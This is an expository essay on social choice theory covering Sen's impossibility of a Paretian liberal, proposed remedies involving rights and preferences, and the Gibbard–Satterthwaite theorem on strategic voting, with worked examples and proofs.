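If Ann wants pink walls in her bedroom and most of her neighbours want them white, majority rule makes them white. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the complaint that this is illiberal, because society should let people choose the colour of their own walls, and whether to sleep on their back or their belly, however many others object.

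Sen turned the complaint into a very weak condition. Each option is a complete description of society, so two options can be alike in everything except Ann's walls. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each be decisive, in both directions, over some pair of options. Person i must have a pair x and y such that x Pᵢ y implies x P y and y Pᵢ x implies y P x, and another person j must have such a pair too. This expresses a right to a private life only if the two options in each pair differ solely in that person's own affairs. The condition is weak because it can be met even if Ann decides the colour of her walls only when everything else in the world, including the colour of Bob's walls, is fixed in one particular way. Sen required two people because a dictatorship would satisfy a condition that required only one.

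### Rights and equal treatment

Anonymity alone rules out minimal liberalism. Suppose Ann has the right to decide between x, in which her walls are pink, and y, in which they are white. If she and Bob disagree about this pair and then exchange rankings, her right reverses the result, but anonymity requires it to stay the same. An anonymous rule cannot have a dictator for the same reason, as shown earlier. No anonymous rule, including majority rule, supermajority rules and the Borda count, can give even one person such a right.

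An anonymous rule can give a person the right to have x ranked above y, but not y above x, only if everyone has the same right. The rule would then rank x above y whenever anyone prefers x. If x is pink walls for Ann and y is white ones, Bob could insist on pink when Ann wants white.

Neutrality causes a different problem. Together with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), it implies what Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) calls strong neutrality, meaning that the collective ranking of two options depends only on who prefers which. Take any options a and b where Ann prefers a to b, and consider a profile in which everyone ranks x against y as they now rank a against b. Ann prefers x to y in that profile, so her right puts x above y, and by strong neutrality a must be above b. Her right over her walls therefore makes her a dictator on every question, including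 whether to go to war. If Bob also has a right, the same argument makes him a dictator, which is impossible when they disagree.

(IIA is not strictly necessary here. Ann's right holds in every profile, so renaming a as x and b as y gives the same result. Arrow's conditions also lead to a dictatorship without neutrality, because under them anyone who prevails on one pair prevails on all.)

A defender of rights can reply that exchanging two people's rankings is the wrong test of equal treatment, because Bob then takes over Ann's wish about her walls rather than a similar wish about his own. Write pw for the option in which Ann's walls are pink and Bob's are white, and suppose Ann ranks the options pw, pp, ww, wp. The amended test exchanges the two people's private matters along with their rankings, so Bob's new ranking is wp, pp, ww, pw, and he wants pink walls for himself. Equal treatment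 then requires only that the two letters also be exchanged in the collective result.

A rule that lets each person decide about their own walls passes the amended test, while a rule that gives this right to Ann but not to Bob fails it. So equal rights are a form of equal treatment, even though they violate anonymity. Majority rule also passes, as does every rule that is both anonymous and neutral, so the test gives no reason to prefer rights to majority voting. The test also assumes that people agree about which matters belong to whom. Geist (2009), in a presentation also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, mentions marijuana and pornography as cases where people may disagree about this.

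### Sen's theorem

Individual rights can conflict with unanimity even when a rule need not satisfy anonymity or neutrality. Sen proved that, under unrestricted domain, no rule whose results are always acyclic (free of cycles of strict preference) satisfies both weak Pareto and minimal liberalism. The theorem does not assume IIA or require a full ranking.

Suppose person 1 has the right to decide between x and y, and person 2 has the right to decide between z and w. From best to worst, person 1 ranks the options w, x, y, z, and person 2 ranks them y, z, w, x. Anyone else in the group has one of these two rankings.

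| Collective preference | Reason |
|---|---|
| x above y | Person 1 prefers x and has the right over this pair |
| y above z | Everyone prefers y to z |
| z above w | Person 2 prefers z and has the right over this pair |
| w above x | Everyone prefers w to x |

The four preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to another. If the two people's pairs share one option, a similar profile gives a cycle of three options. If both people have a right over the same pair, their rights contradict each other whenever the two disagree about it. The proof uses each right in only one direction, so one-way rights generally lead to the same conflict.

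Majority rule avoids this cycle because it respects neither right. With just these two voters, x ties with y and z ties with w, while w beats x and y beats z, so w and y are undefeated.

Sen's own illustration has three options and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
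| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but he would rather endure it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but he would rather see Prude educated by it. Each man has the right to choose between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Prude uses his right to rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd uses his to rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Respecting both rights therefore means that Lewd reads the book, even though both men would prefer that Prude read it.

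Raising the majority needed to override individual rights would not fully answer the complaint about Ann's walls, because even a requirement of unanimity is not enough to protect rights. In the story of the book, the two men unanimously prefer an outcome that their rights exclude. Weak Pareto requires a rule to follow a vote only when it is unanimous, and even that can conflict with individual rights. Sen concluded that someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle.

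Dropping acyclicity is a possible way out, but not an attractive one. Geist describes a rule that respects both men's rights and their shared preference when only two options are available. When all three are available, the rule has Prude read the book, ignoring his right even though leaving the book unread is still possible. If a right also rules out an option whenever the alternative its holder prefers is available, and weak Pareto rules out an option whenever everyone prefers an available alternative, no option can win.

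### Weakening the rights

The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham objected that liberalism includes no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect the welfare of others. Since Prude is upset by what Lewd reads, liberal principles would then imply nothing about the book. Sen (1971), in a reply that kept the title *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, argued that this version of liberalism protects people only when nobody objects. It could never conflict with the Pareto principle, because it requires nothing beyond that principle.

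Gibbard looked for a way to limit rights without making them meaningless. He began by making them broader. If Ann may choose her colour when Bob's walls are white, it is odd to deny her the choice when they are pink, so he gave each person a right over every pair of options that differ only in that person's private matters. These rights can conflict with each other even without weak Pareto. If Ann wants her walls to match Bob's and Bob wants his to differ from hers, then whatever colours the walls are, one of them has a right to a change that he or she prefers.

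- When Bob's walls are white, Ann wants white, so ww is above pw.
- When Ann's walls are pink, Bob wants white, so pw is above pp.
- When Bob's walls are pink, Ann wants pink, so pp is above wp.
- When Ann's walls are white, Bob wants pink, so wp is above ww.

Every option loses to another. Gibbard and the economist Michael Farrell found that rights are consistent with each other in every profile exactly when the pairs they cover never form a loop involving more than one person's rights. Here the four options form such a loop, a square with each side belonging to Ann or Bob.

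One remedy is to protect only unconditional preferences. Ann gets her way on white walls only if she prefers white whatever colour Bob has. In the matching case neither of them has such a preference, so the rights do not apply. But Gibbard showed that even these weaker rights conflict with weak Pareto. Suppose Ann wants white walls for herself and, even more strongly, for Bob, while Bob wants pink walls for both of them and cares more about Ann's:

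| Person | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | ww | pw | wp | pp |
| Bob | pp | pw | wp | ww |

Their rights rule out every option except wp, in which each has the colour they want at home. But both prefer pw, in which each gets the colour they want next door but not at home.

Gibbard's solution was to let people waive their rights, in line with the libertarian tradition that people may bargain their rights away. Ann could use her right to replace pw with ww, but Bob would then use his to replace ww with wp, which she likes less than pw. Under Gibbard's rule, a person's right lapses if using it could lead, through a chain of other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to something the person likes no better than the starting point. Gibbard proved that these waivable rights are always compatible with weak Pareto. In this example, Ann and Bob both waive their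 rights and pw wins. In the book story, Prude waives his right not to read the book, because leaving it unread would let Lewd take it.

Suzumura finds the result for the walls hard to accept, since each person ends up with a colour they dislike whichever colour the other has. Jerry Kelly, a social choice theorist, argued that a right should not lapse when the chain ends in something as good as the starting point, because its holder has then lost nothing. Suzumura proved that this small change to Gibbard's rule brings the impossibility back. Suppose, in the matching case, that Ann is indifferent between the two ways of differing and Bob between the two ways of matching. If Ann uses her right to replace pw with ww, Bob replaces ww with wp, which is as good for her as pw. Her right therefore lapses under Gibbard's rule but not under Kelly's. The same holds for the other three moves, so Kelly's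 version rules out all four options.

Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan suggested that people trade rights instead. Prude would acquire the right to decide whether Lewd reads the book, and Lewd the right to decide whether Prude does. Each then controls the matter he cares about more, and Prude reads the book. Suzumura objects that it is paternalism to let one man decide what another reads according to his own preferences rather than the reader's. Trading can also create new conflicts. In one of his examples, the pairs covered by rights form the chain y–x–v–z–w, which has no loop. After the two people trade, their rights cover the three pairs among x, v and z, which form a loop.

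### Discounting meddlesome preferences

Julian Blau located the problem in the preferences instead of the rights. In Sen's four-option profile, person 1 ranks w, x, y, z. The choice between x and y is person 1's private matter, and the choice between w and z is person 2's. Because x and y lie between w and z in the ranking, person 1 prefers w to z more strongly than x to y. Person 1 is therefore meddlesome, and so are person 2, Prude and Lewd.

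When only two people have rights, and each has one, a conflict with weak Pareto always involves two meddlers. Suppose person 1's right puts x above y and person 2's right puts z above w. A cycle then also needs everyone to prefer y to z and w to x, so person 1 must rank the alternatives w, x, y, z and person 2 must rank them y, z, w, x. Both are meddlers because each ranks the other's pair the opposite way from its owner, with their own pair in between. One way out is to suspend a person's right when that person meddles, but it seems wrong for Lewd to lose his right to read a book because of what he thinks Prude should read.

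The remedy also fails with three people. Suppose Ann has the right to decide between a and b, Bob between c and d, and Carol between e and f.

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ann | f, a, d, e, b, c |
| Bob | b, c, f, a, d, e |
| Carol | d, e, b, c, f, a |

The rights of Ann, Bob and Carol put a above b, c above d and e above f, respectively. Everyone prefers b to c, d to e and f to a, which completes a cycle of six options. Nobody meddles in Blau's sense. Ann, for example, disagrees with Bob about c and d, and with Carol about e and f, but neither pair encloses a and b in her ranking. The three rankings form Condorcet's cycle, with the unanimous pairs fa, de and bc in place of single options.

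Sen's preferred response was to limit the Pareto principle according to which of their preferences people want counted. Prude may prefer reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it, yet think this preference should not affect whether Lewd reads it. Suzumura makes this exact by calling people liberal if they want only those of their preferences to count that are compatible with some ranking that respects everyone's rights. Rights over the book give the ranking "Lewd reads it", "nobody reads it", "Prude reads it". If Prude is liberal, he keeps his preference for nobody reading the book over reading it himself and withdraws the one that clashes with Lewd's right. Lewd then reads the book. The result is the same if Lewd is liberal instead.

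One liberal person is enough to resolve the conflict, however large the group, because withdrawing one preference breaks the unanimity. The result may depend on who that person is. In the four-option profile, Suzumura's method can choose x if person 1 is liberal and z if person 2 is. If nobody is liberal, the conflict remains. A society would find it even harder to discount preferences that people have not withdrawn themselves. Geist points out that evidence about motives is only indirect. Prude, for example, may worry about how Lewd will behave after reading the book, which is a social concern rather than nosiness.

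Suzumura also shows that comparing different people's welfare can resolve the conflict. Under his rule, a person's right to x over y gives way if the worst-off person under y is at least as well off as the worst-off person under x. Suppose person 2 in the four-option profile has a disability and is worse off than person 1 in every option. Person 1's right to x over y gives way because person 2 prefers y. Person 2's right to z over w stands and excludes w. Weak Pareto excludes x and z, so y wins. However, person 1 loses control of a private matter whenever person 2 objects. The rule also relies on welfare comparisons between people, which Arrow deliberately left out.

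### Rights as limits on what the group decides

The philosopher Robert Nozick questioned whether rights belong in a collective ranking. If a person has the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, options in which that person lives in New York are no longer candidates for collective choice. People exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and the group decides whatever is left. On this view, Prude declines the book and Lewd takes it, which leaves the group nothing to decide. No cycle arises because the group never ranks the three outcomes.

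Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed a similar idea in 1992, in a paper that Suzumura's collection reprints. They represent rights as permitted strategies in a game form, which lists the players, their strategies, the possible outcomes and the outcome each combination of strategies produces. Ann's right to choose the color of her walls means that "pink" and "white" are both permitted strategies for her, and that no one else is permitted to stop her.

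They argue that this fits the ordinary idea of a right better than Sen's condition does. Suppose, in the matching case, that Ann ranks the options ww, pp, pw, wp and Bob ranks them pw, wp, ww, pp. Neither knows the other's preferences or choice, and each wants to avoid the worst outcome. Ann chooses pink, because white could give her wp. Bob chooses white, because pink could give him pp. The result is pw. Ann would have preferred ww, which differs only in the colour of her own walls, so if she is decisive over that pair, the result violates her right under Sen's condition. Yet she chose her colour freely, without knowing Bob's choice, and nobody interfered.

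The approach also covers rights that have little to do with preferences. For example, the state must not persecute a man for being a Hindu, even if he would welcome martyrdom. Other rights depend on what someone else does first. A person may accept or decline an invitation to a party, but has no right to attend without one. Sen replied to such views that people have rights over matters they cannot control themselves, such as whether they receive a Hindu cremation. Gaertner and his co-authors accept this point and allow another person to act for the right-holder by making the choice the right-holder would have made.

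Rights of this kind never contradict each other, because any combination of permitted moves produces some outcome. They can still conflict with unanimity. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have a copy of the book:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Neither reads | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Both read |
| Lewd | Both read | Only Prude reads | Only Lewd reads | Neither reads |

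Whatever Lewd does, Prude prefers not to read, and whatever Prude does, Lewd prefers to read. So only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leads to an outcome that both like less than another possible outcome. Suzumura shows that if each player could predict how the other would respond to his plans, the outcome they both prefer could be stable. The same method finds no stable outcome in a matching case. Nozick's approach therefore removes the cycle but still violates the Pareto principle. Gaertner and his co-authors expect the conflict to persist under virtually every plausible concept of rights.

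The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom holds that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that the formal structure of this account is so close to that of minimal liberalism that the account is also open to a version of Sen's paradox.

Jonathan Riley finds a different solution in the work of John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who defended individual liberty. Riley applies the Pareto principle first to the choice of a code of rights, and then to the choices people make in keeping with that code. Unanimous preferences about who should read a book therefore cannot override a right that the code grants. Riley also separates having a right from using it in a particular way. Prude may choose to read the book, but nobody may use his general preferences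 as a reason to make him. This explains why a liberal need not regard Lewd's reading of the book as a failure, but it gives unanimity a smaller role. Even then, people may not agree on a code. Suzumura argues that Sen's conflict can return when a society decides which rights to grant.

Mill's own principle depends on a distinction between interests and preferences. As Green (2019) states it in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, a group may make any change that its members agree on, provided the change doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside the group. On a narrow view of interests, Prude's disgust at what Lewd reads does not count as damage. Mill's principle therefore permits every change that satisfies the Pareto principle, and usually more.

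Green proves that, given some conditions on how people trade interests off against each other, the two principles permit exactly the same changes if people meet two requirements. They must care only about their own and others' interests, and they must never oppose a change that serves their own interests at least as well and that everyone else likes at least as much. If Lewd's reading does not affect Prude's interests, Prude violates the second requirement, and the conflict in the story comes from the kind of objection that Mill thought should not count.

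### How often rights and unanimity conflict

When two people each have a right over a separate pair among four options, their rights very rarely conflict with weak Pareto. Dougherty and Edward cite Blau's count in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*. There are 75 rankings of four options, counting ties, so two people have 75² = 5,625 possible profiles. Only four of these produce a conflict, one for each combination of directions in which the two can use their rights.

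Dougherty and Edward used computer simulations to study larger groups and more rights. They placed people and 50 options at random in a square, assumed that people prefer closer options, and gave each person rights over randomly chosen pairs of options. The table shows the percentage of 500,000 trials in which rights, weak Pareto and acyclicity conflicted.

| People | 1 right each | 10 rights each | 20 rights each |
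|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 67.6 | 94.7 |
| 41 | 27.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 60 | 70.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Conflicts become more common as the group grows, even though unanimous agreement becomes rarer. On average, three people all agreed on about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of options, but 41 people all agreed on only 3.7. Most of the conflicts in large groups are therefore between the rights themselves. Sixty people with 20 rights each decide 1,200 of the 1,225 pairs. These rights also have nothing to do with privacy, because a random pair of options can differ in ways that affect everyone. The figures were lower when people's positions formed two clusters instead of being spread evenly.

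Dougherty and Edward also tried a model closer to Sen's examples. Each of three people has one private matter with two possibilities, such as sleeping on their back or belly, which gives eight options. Each person controls the ranking of any two options that differ only in his or her own matter. When all rankings were equally likely, a conflict arose in 66.6 per cent of trials.

This is far more often than in Blau's count, largely because the rights are broader. Even with two people, these rights cover all four sides of the square of options. Each side is equally likely to point in either direction, and two of the 16 combinations of directions form a cycle. The rights therefore contradict each other in one profile out of eight, before counting any conflicts with weak Pareto.

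The assumption that all rankings are equally likely matters at least as much. It makes Ann as likely to have strong feelings about Bob's walls as about her own. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which each person's welfare depends only on his or her own private world. Society can then respect everyone's rights without difficulty. Parikh adds that this independence often fails, as when a man who sleeps on his back snores and keeps his wife awake.

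The conflict can disappear even if people care about each other's affairs. Suppose each person ranks options first by their own private matter and uses other people's matters only to break ties. When someone's right puts one option above another, the higher option increases by one the number of people who get the private choice they want. A unanimous preference never lowers that number, because nobody prefers an option that gives them a worse private choice. A cycle would have to return to the same number, so it could not include any use of a right, and unanimous preferences cannot form a cycle by themselves. Everyone can therefore control their own walls while the group follows every unanimous preference.

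## Strategic voting and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's and Sen's theorems concern voters' true preferences, but in an election voters may rank the options falsely to get a better result. Condorcet and others raised this objection to the Borda count soon after Borda proposed it. Borda replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men" (Dowding and van Hees 2006, *In Praise of Manipulation*).

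A social choice function f is strategy-proof if no voter can get a preferred result by reporting a false ranking. Formally, there must be no profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩, voter i and false ranking Rᵢ′ for which f(R₁, …, Rᵢ′, …, Rₙ) Pᵢ f(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ). A function is manipulable if even one voter can gain this way in even one profile.

Dasgupta and Maskin give two reasons for wanting strategy-proofness. First, if voters misreport their preferences, the rule works from distorted inputs and no longer produces the results people chose it for. Second, strategic voting burdens voters. A conscientious voter already has to study the candidates' characters, records and positions, and under a manipulable rule she must also find out what others prefer and how they are likely to vote.

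### Manipulating plurality rule and the Borda count

In the stylised Republican primary from the first section, Kasich's supporters prefer Rubio to Trump and can stop Trump by voting for Rubio. The table shows the votes out of every 100.

| Candidate | Honest votes | Votes if Kasich's supporters choose Rubio |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 40 | 40 |
| Rubio | 35 | 60 |
| Kasich | 25 | 0 |

At least six of them have to switch, so they need to know how the others will vote and to coordinate. The standard definition of strategy-proofness concerns one voter acting alone, but plurality rule is not strategy-proof in this sense either. If Trump and Rubio had 40 votes each, Kasich had 20 and ties went to Trump, a single Kasich supporter could elect Rubio by switching to him.

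The Borda count is also manipulable, and the 15-voter profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that earlier showed its violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) shows this too. One voter ranks the options y, x, z, w; six rank them x, z, w, y; and eight rank them z, x, y, w. Each ballot gives four points to its first choice, three to its second, two to its third and one to its last.

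| Option | Honest total | Total if the first voter reports x, y, w, z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 51 | 52 |
| y | 26 | 25 |
| z | 52 | 51 |
| w | 21 | 22 |

The first voter prefers x to z and so benefits from the false ballot. The voter must both move x to the top and move z to the bottom, because either change alone would only produce a tie. With this ballot, one voter defeats an option that eight of the 15 voters rank first.

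### Why majority voting is manipulable

Any social choice function that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one can be manipulated. The proof uses Condorcet's example, in which voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. There is no Condorcet winner, and whichever option the function chooses, one voter ranks it last. If that voter moves their second choice to the top, it becomes the Condorcet winner, so the function elects it and the voter gains.

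| Winner if all are honest | Voter who ranks it last | False ballot | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | C, B, A | C |
| B | 3 | A, C, B | A |
| C | 1 | B, A, C | B |

Suppose A wins. If voter 2 moves C to the top, voters 2 and 3 both rank C first, so C beats A and B by 2 to 1 and must win, and voter 2 prefers C to A. If B wins instead, voter 3 can move A to the top, so that voters 1 and 3 both rank A first and A wins. If C wins, voter 1 can move B to the top, so that voters 1 and 2 both rank B first and B wins.

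The argument extends to any larger odd number of voters, because adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves every majority margin unchanged, so the same false ballots still work. It also extends to more options. If everyone ranks a fourth option last and the function elects it, any of the three original voters can gain in the same way. A textbook published by Macmillan presents the result for three candidates as a weak version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which also covers every other rule.

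Majority voting is open to manipulation because it can produce cycles. If x is a Condorcet winner, a voter who prefers y to x already ranks y above x and can do nothing more to help y beat x. No voter can therefore replace one Condorcet winner with another they prefer. A successful manipulation must either start from a profile without a Condorcet winner, as here, or create such a profile.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

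The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to social choice functions that name exactly one winner for every possible profile and allow at least three options to win. If such a function is strategy-proof, it has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the options that can win always wins. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed an existing conjecture that no voting system can prevent strategic voting, and Satterthwaite reached the same result independently.

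The theorem depends on each of its assumptions. If only two options can win, majority voting between them is strategy-proof, however many other options appear on the ballot. Restricting the possible rankings can also allow fair strategy-proof rules, as a later section explains. The theorem does not cover rules that use lotteries or name several winners, which the next section discusses.

A dictatorship is trivially strategy-proof, because the dictator always gets their favourite and no other ballot affects the result. Conitzer and Walsh write in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that, with three or more options, a voting rule must be dictatorial, make it impossible for some option to win, or be manipulable. Few electorates would accept either of the first two kinds of rule, so most have to use a manipulable one.

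### From strategy-proofness to a dictator

The proof turns the social choice function into a collective ranking and then applies Arrow's theorem. This version assumes that voters have strict rankings and that every option can win.

**Strong monotonicity.** Suppose x wins, and some voters then change their ballots without moving any option from below x to above it. Strong monotonicity requires that x still win, however they reorder the other options. This is much stronger than the monotonicity of earlier sections, which requires only that extra support never harm an option. Plurality rule violates strong monotonicity in the Republican example. When Kasich's supporters put Rubio first, nobody moves any option from below Trump to above him, yet Trump loses.

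Every strategy-proof function is strongly monotonic. It is enough to consider a change by one voter, Ann, because a change by several voters can be made one voter at a time. Suppose x wins with her old ballot and a different alternative, y, wins with her new one, which places nothing new above x. The old ballot must rank x above y, since otherwise Ann would gain by submitting the new ballot when the old one is her true ranking. The new ballot therefore also ranks x above y. But then Ann would gain by submitting the old ballot when the new one is her true ranking, which contradicts strategy-proofness.

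**Unanimity.** If everyone prefers x to y, then y cannot win. Since x can win, it wins under some profile. By strong monotonicity, x still wins if every voter moves it to the top and reorders the rest in any way. So x wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Now suppose y wins although everyone prefers x to y. Moving x to the top of every ballot places nothing new above y, so y still wins by strong monotonicity. But x must also win because everyone now ranks it first, which is a contradiction.

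**A collective ranking.** To compare x with y, move both to the top of every ballot, keeping the order in which each voter ranks them. By unanimity, one of the two wins. Place that one above the other. As *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain* points out, many proofs of the theorem build a collective ranking in this way. The result meets Arrow's conditions:

- It meets weak Pareto, because if everyone prefers x to y, x is at the top of every altered ballot and wins.
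- It meets IIA, because strong monotonicity makes the order of the options below x and y irrelevant. Only the voters' preferences between x and y can affect which of them wins.
- It is transitive. For any three options, move all three to the top of every ballot. One of them wins, say x. If every voter then moves y below the other two, nothing new is above x, so x still wins, and this shows that x is above z. In the same way, x is above y. A cycle is therefore impossible, because in a cycle each of the three options is below one of the others.

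By Arrow's theorem, this collective ranking has a dictator, a voter whose preferences always prevail. If x wins the original election, it still wins when the voters move x and any other option to the top, so x is above every other option in the collective ranking. The winner is therefore always the dictator's favourite.

Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, gives a computer-checked derivation of the theorem from Arrow's.

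The third step shows why the familiar rules are open to strategic voting. When x and y fill the first two places on every ballot, plurality rule, the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule elect whichever the majority prefers. The collective preference built from any of these rules is therefore the pairwise majority preference, which forms a cycle in Condorcet's example. A strongly monotonic function cannot produce a cycle, so none of these rules is strategy-proof.

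The same holds for any rule that treats voters alike and options alike, at least when the number of voters is odd. As the section on two options showed, a strategy-proof rule of this kind must follow the majority when only two options are in contention, so it would run into the same cycle that keeps majority rule from giving a ranking. Dasgupta and Maskin state the general result that no rule with a clear winner can be anonymous, neutral and strategy-proof when all rankings are possible.

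### What the theorem has to do with IIA

After the first step, the proof uses only strong monotonicity and the fact that every option can win, so that part also proves the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a social choice function with at least three options has a dictator if it is strongly monotonic and elects an option whenever everyone ranks it first.

*The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness* (Muller and Satterthwaite, 1977) uses the name "strong positive association" for strong monotonicity, which is equivalent to strategy-proofness when every strict ranking is possible. The first step of the proof above shows that strategy-proofness implies strong monotonicity. For the converse, suppose the function is strongly monotonic but Ann, who prefers y to x, can change the winner from x to y with a false ballot. Suppose she instead ranks y first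 and x second. Compared with her false ballot, this places nothing new above y, so y must win. Compared with her honest ballot, it places nothing new above x, since y was already above x, so x must win. Since x and y cannot both win, Ann cannot have such a false ballot.

Reny (2001), in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, prints proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem in parallel columns. Both start from a profile in which everyone ranks a first and b last, and then raise b to the top of one ballot after another. At some point b replaces a, at the top of the collective ranking in Arrow's case and as the winner in Muller–Satterthwaite's. Both proofs show that the voter whose ballot causes this change is a dictator. The Arrow proof uses IIA where the other uses strong monotonicity, and the remaining steps are nearly the same. Reny concludes that the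 two theorems have the same logical basis. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root of Arrow's and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems*, derive Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from one principle that applies to rankings as well as to single winners.

Maskin's example of 100 voters, in which the Borda count violates IIA, also shows that the count violates strong monotonicity and can reward lying. Suppose the honest ranking of the 45 voters is x, y, z, so that y wins. They have a reason to lie, because x wins if they report x, z, y instead. Changing their false ballots back to the honest ones moves nothing above x, yet x loses, which violates strong monotonicity.

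This is a stronger defence of IIA than the claim that it keeps out irrelevant information. Critics of IIA want a rule to use the position of a third option as a sign of how strongly voters prefer x to y. But if that position can decide between x and y, some voters have a reason to misreport where they rank the third option. The defence is limited because strong monotonicity restricts only the choice of winner, whereas IIA restricts the whole collective ranking.

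Majority rule satisfies IIA and avoids the dictator in Arrow's theorem because it allows the collective preference to form a cycle. A function that must select one winner has to pick an option from the cycle, and the voter who ranks that option last can then gain by misreporting their preferences.

### Grading the candidates

Letting voters grade the options offers a way round Arrow's theorem, provided that the grades mean roughly the same thing to everyone, but it does not prevent tactical voting. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a voter who grades two candidates on a ten-point scale and thinks that x deserves 8 and y deserves 7. To help x as much as possible, she should give x 10 and y 1.

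Suppose there are two other voters, with the grades shown here:

| | Honest: x | Honest: y | Tactical: x | Tactical: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Voter 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Middle grade | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

If voter 1 grades honestly, y wins whether the group adds up the grades or compares the middle ones. If she exaggerates, x wins under both methods. When the group compares middle grades, she gains nothing by raising her grade for x from 8 to 10, because x's middle grade stays at 6, but lowering her grade for y still works. If all three voters give 10 to their preferred candidate and 1 to the other, adding up the grades gives the same result as a majority vote.

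Dasgupta and Maskin prove that a strategy-proof rule with a clear winner can use grades only to record rankings. Suppose that, with everyone else's ballots fixed, one voter has two possible sets of grades that put the candidates in the same order but produce different winners. If her honest grades elect the candidate she likes less, she gains by submitting the other set. A strategy-proof rule must therefore elect the same candidate from both sets. Because only rankings count, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

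Gibbard's own theorem is more general and covers ballots of any kind, so redesigning the ballot cannot remove the need for tactics. It concerns game forms, the structures of players, strategies and outcomes that can also represent rights. A strategy is dominant for a player if it does at least as well as every other strategy, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that if at least three outcomes are possible and every player has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, then one player is a dictator. If there were no dictator, the players could give their rankings to a clerk who cast the dominant ballot for each of them. This procedure would be a strategy-proof social choice function without a dictator, which cannot exist.

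### Is tactical voting a defect?

The political scientist William Riker thought the theorem damaged the idea that elections express the will of the people. Even if a community agrees on a voting method and treats its results as the popular will, he argued, the method is manipulable, so nobody can be sure that a given result was not manipulated. The theorem itself shows only that some voter could gain by voting strategically in some profile. That profile may not be the actual one, and the voter may not notice the opportunity or want to take it.

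Dowding and van Hees question whether tactical voting is dishonest. Some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore in the 2000 American election because Nader had no real chance of winning and they preferred Gore to George W. Bush. They wanted Gore to win and voted for him. Dowding and van Hees compare them to someone who prefers champagne but buys beer because he cannot afford champagne. They call this sincere manipulation, in which voters bring about a result by ranking it first on their ballots.

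Insincere manipulation means voting for one option in order to elect another. Suppose a committee of four keeps the status quo, x, unless some other option has more first places than any rival. From best to worst, its members rank the options y, z, x; x, y, z; z, x, y; and z, y, x. If everyone votes honestly, z wins with two first places. But if the second member, who likes z least, puts y first, y and z tie with two first places each, and his favourite, x, stays in place.

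Dowding and van Hees prove that a rule is immune to insincere manipulation exactly when it meets a condition they call top-monotonicity. Under this condition, a winning option keeps winning if some voters move it to the top of their ballots, even if they also reorder the other options. Plurality rule with a fixed order for breaking ties meets the condition, because such a change gives the winner more votes and its rivals no more than before. They say this is a strong argument for plurality rule for anyone who objects only to insincerity. The Borda count does badly by the same standard. In the 15-voter example, moving x to the top does not give it an outright win unless the voter also claims to prefer w to z.

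Condorcet-consistent rules come between these two. If a false ballot makes y a Condorcet winner, the same voters could have elected y by ranking it first, since y would then do at least as well against every rival. All three manipulations in the table for Condorcet's example are sincere in this sense. Insincere manipulation can succeed only if it leaves no Condorcet winner, so that the result depends on how the rule resolves the cycle or tie.

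Other objections to strategic voting do not depend on its being dishonest. Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis lists five harms. Skilled voters gain an advantage over unskilled ones. People waste effort finding out one another's preferences. Voters have a reason to hide their preferences. Constituents cannot tell from a politician's voting record what he really supports. Results depend on voters' guesses about each other.

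Dowding and van Hees reply that most of these problems come from unequal information, and that an incentive to learn how the voting method works and what other citizens want is good for a democracy. They also note that strategy-proof rules do not prevent deceit. In a race between two candidates, Bush's supporters could pretend to favour Gore so that Gore's real supporters would think him safe and stay at home. They argue that constituents mainly need to know how their representatives voted. They regard unpredictable results as the strongest of the five objections, and accept that manipulation will do great harm in some cases.

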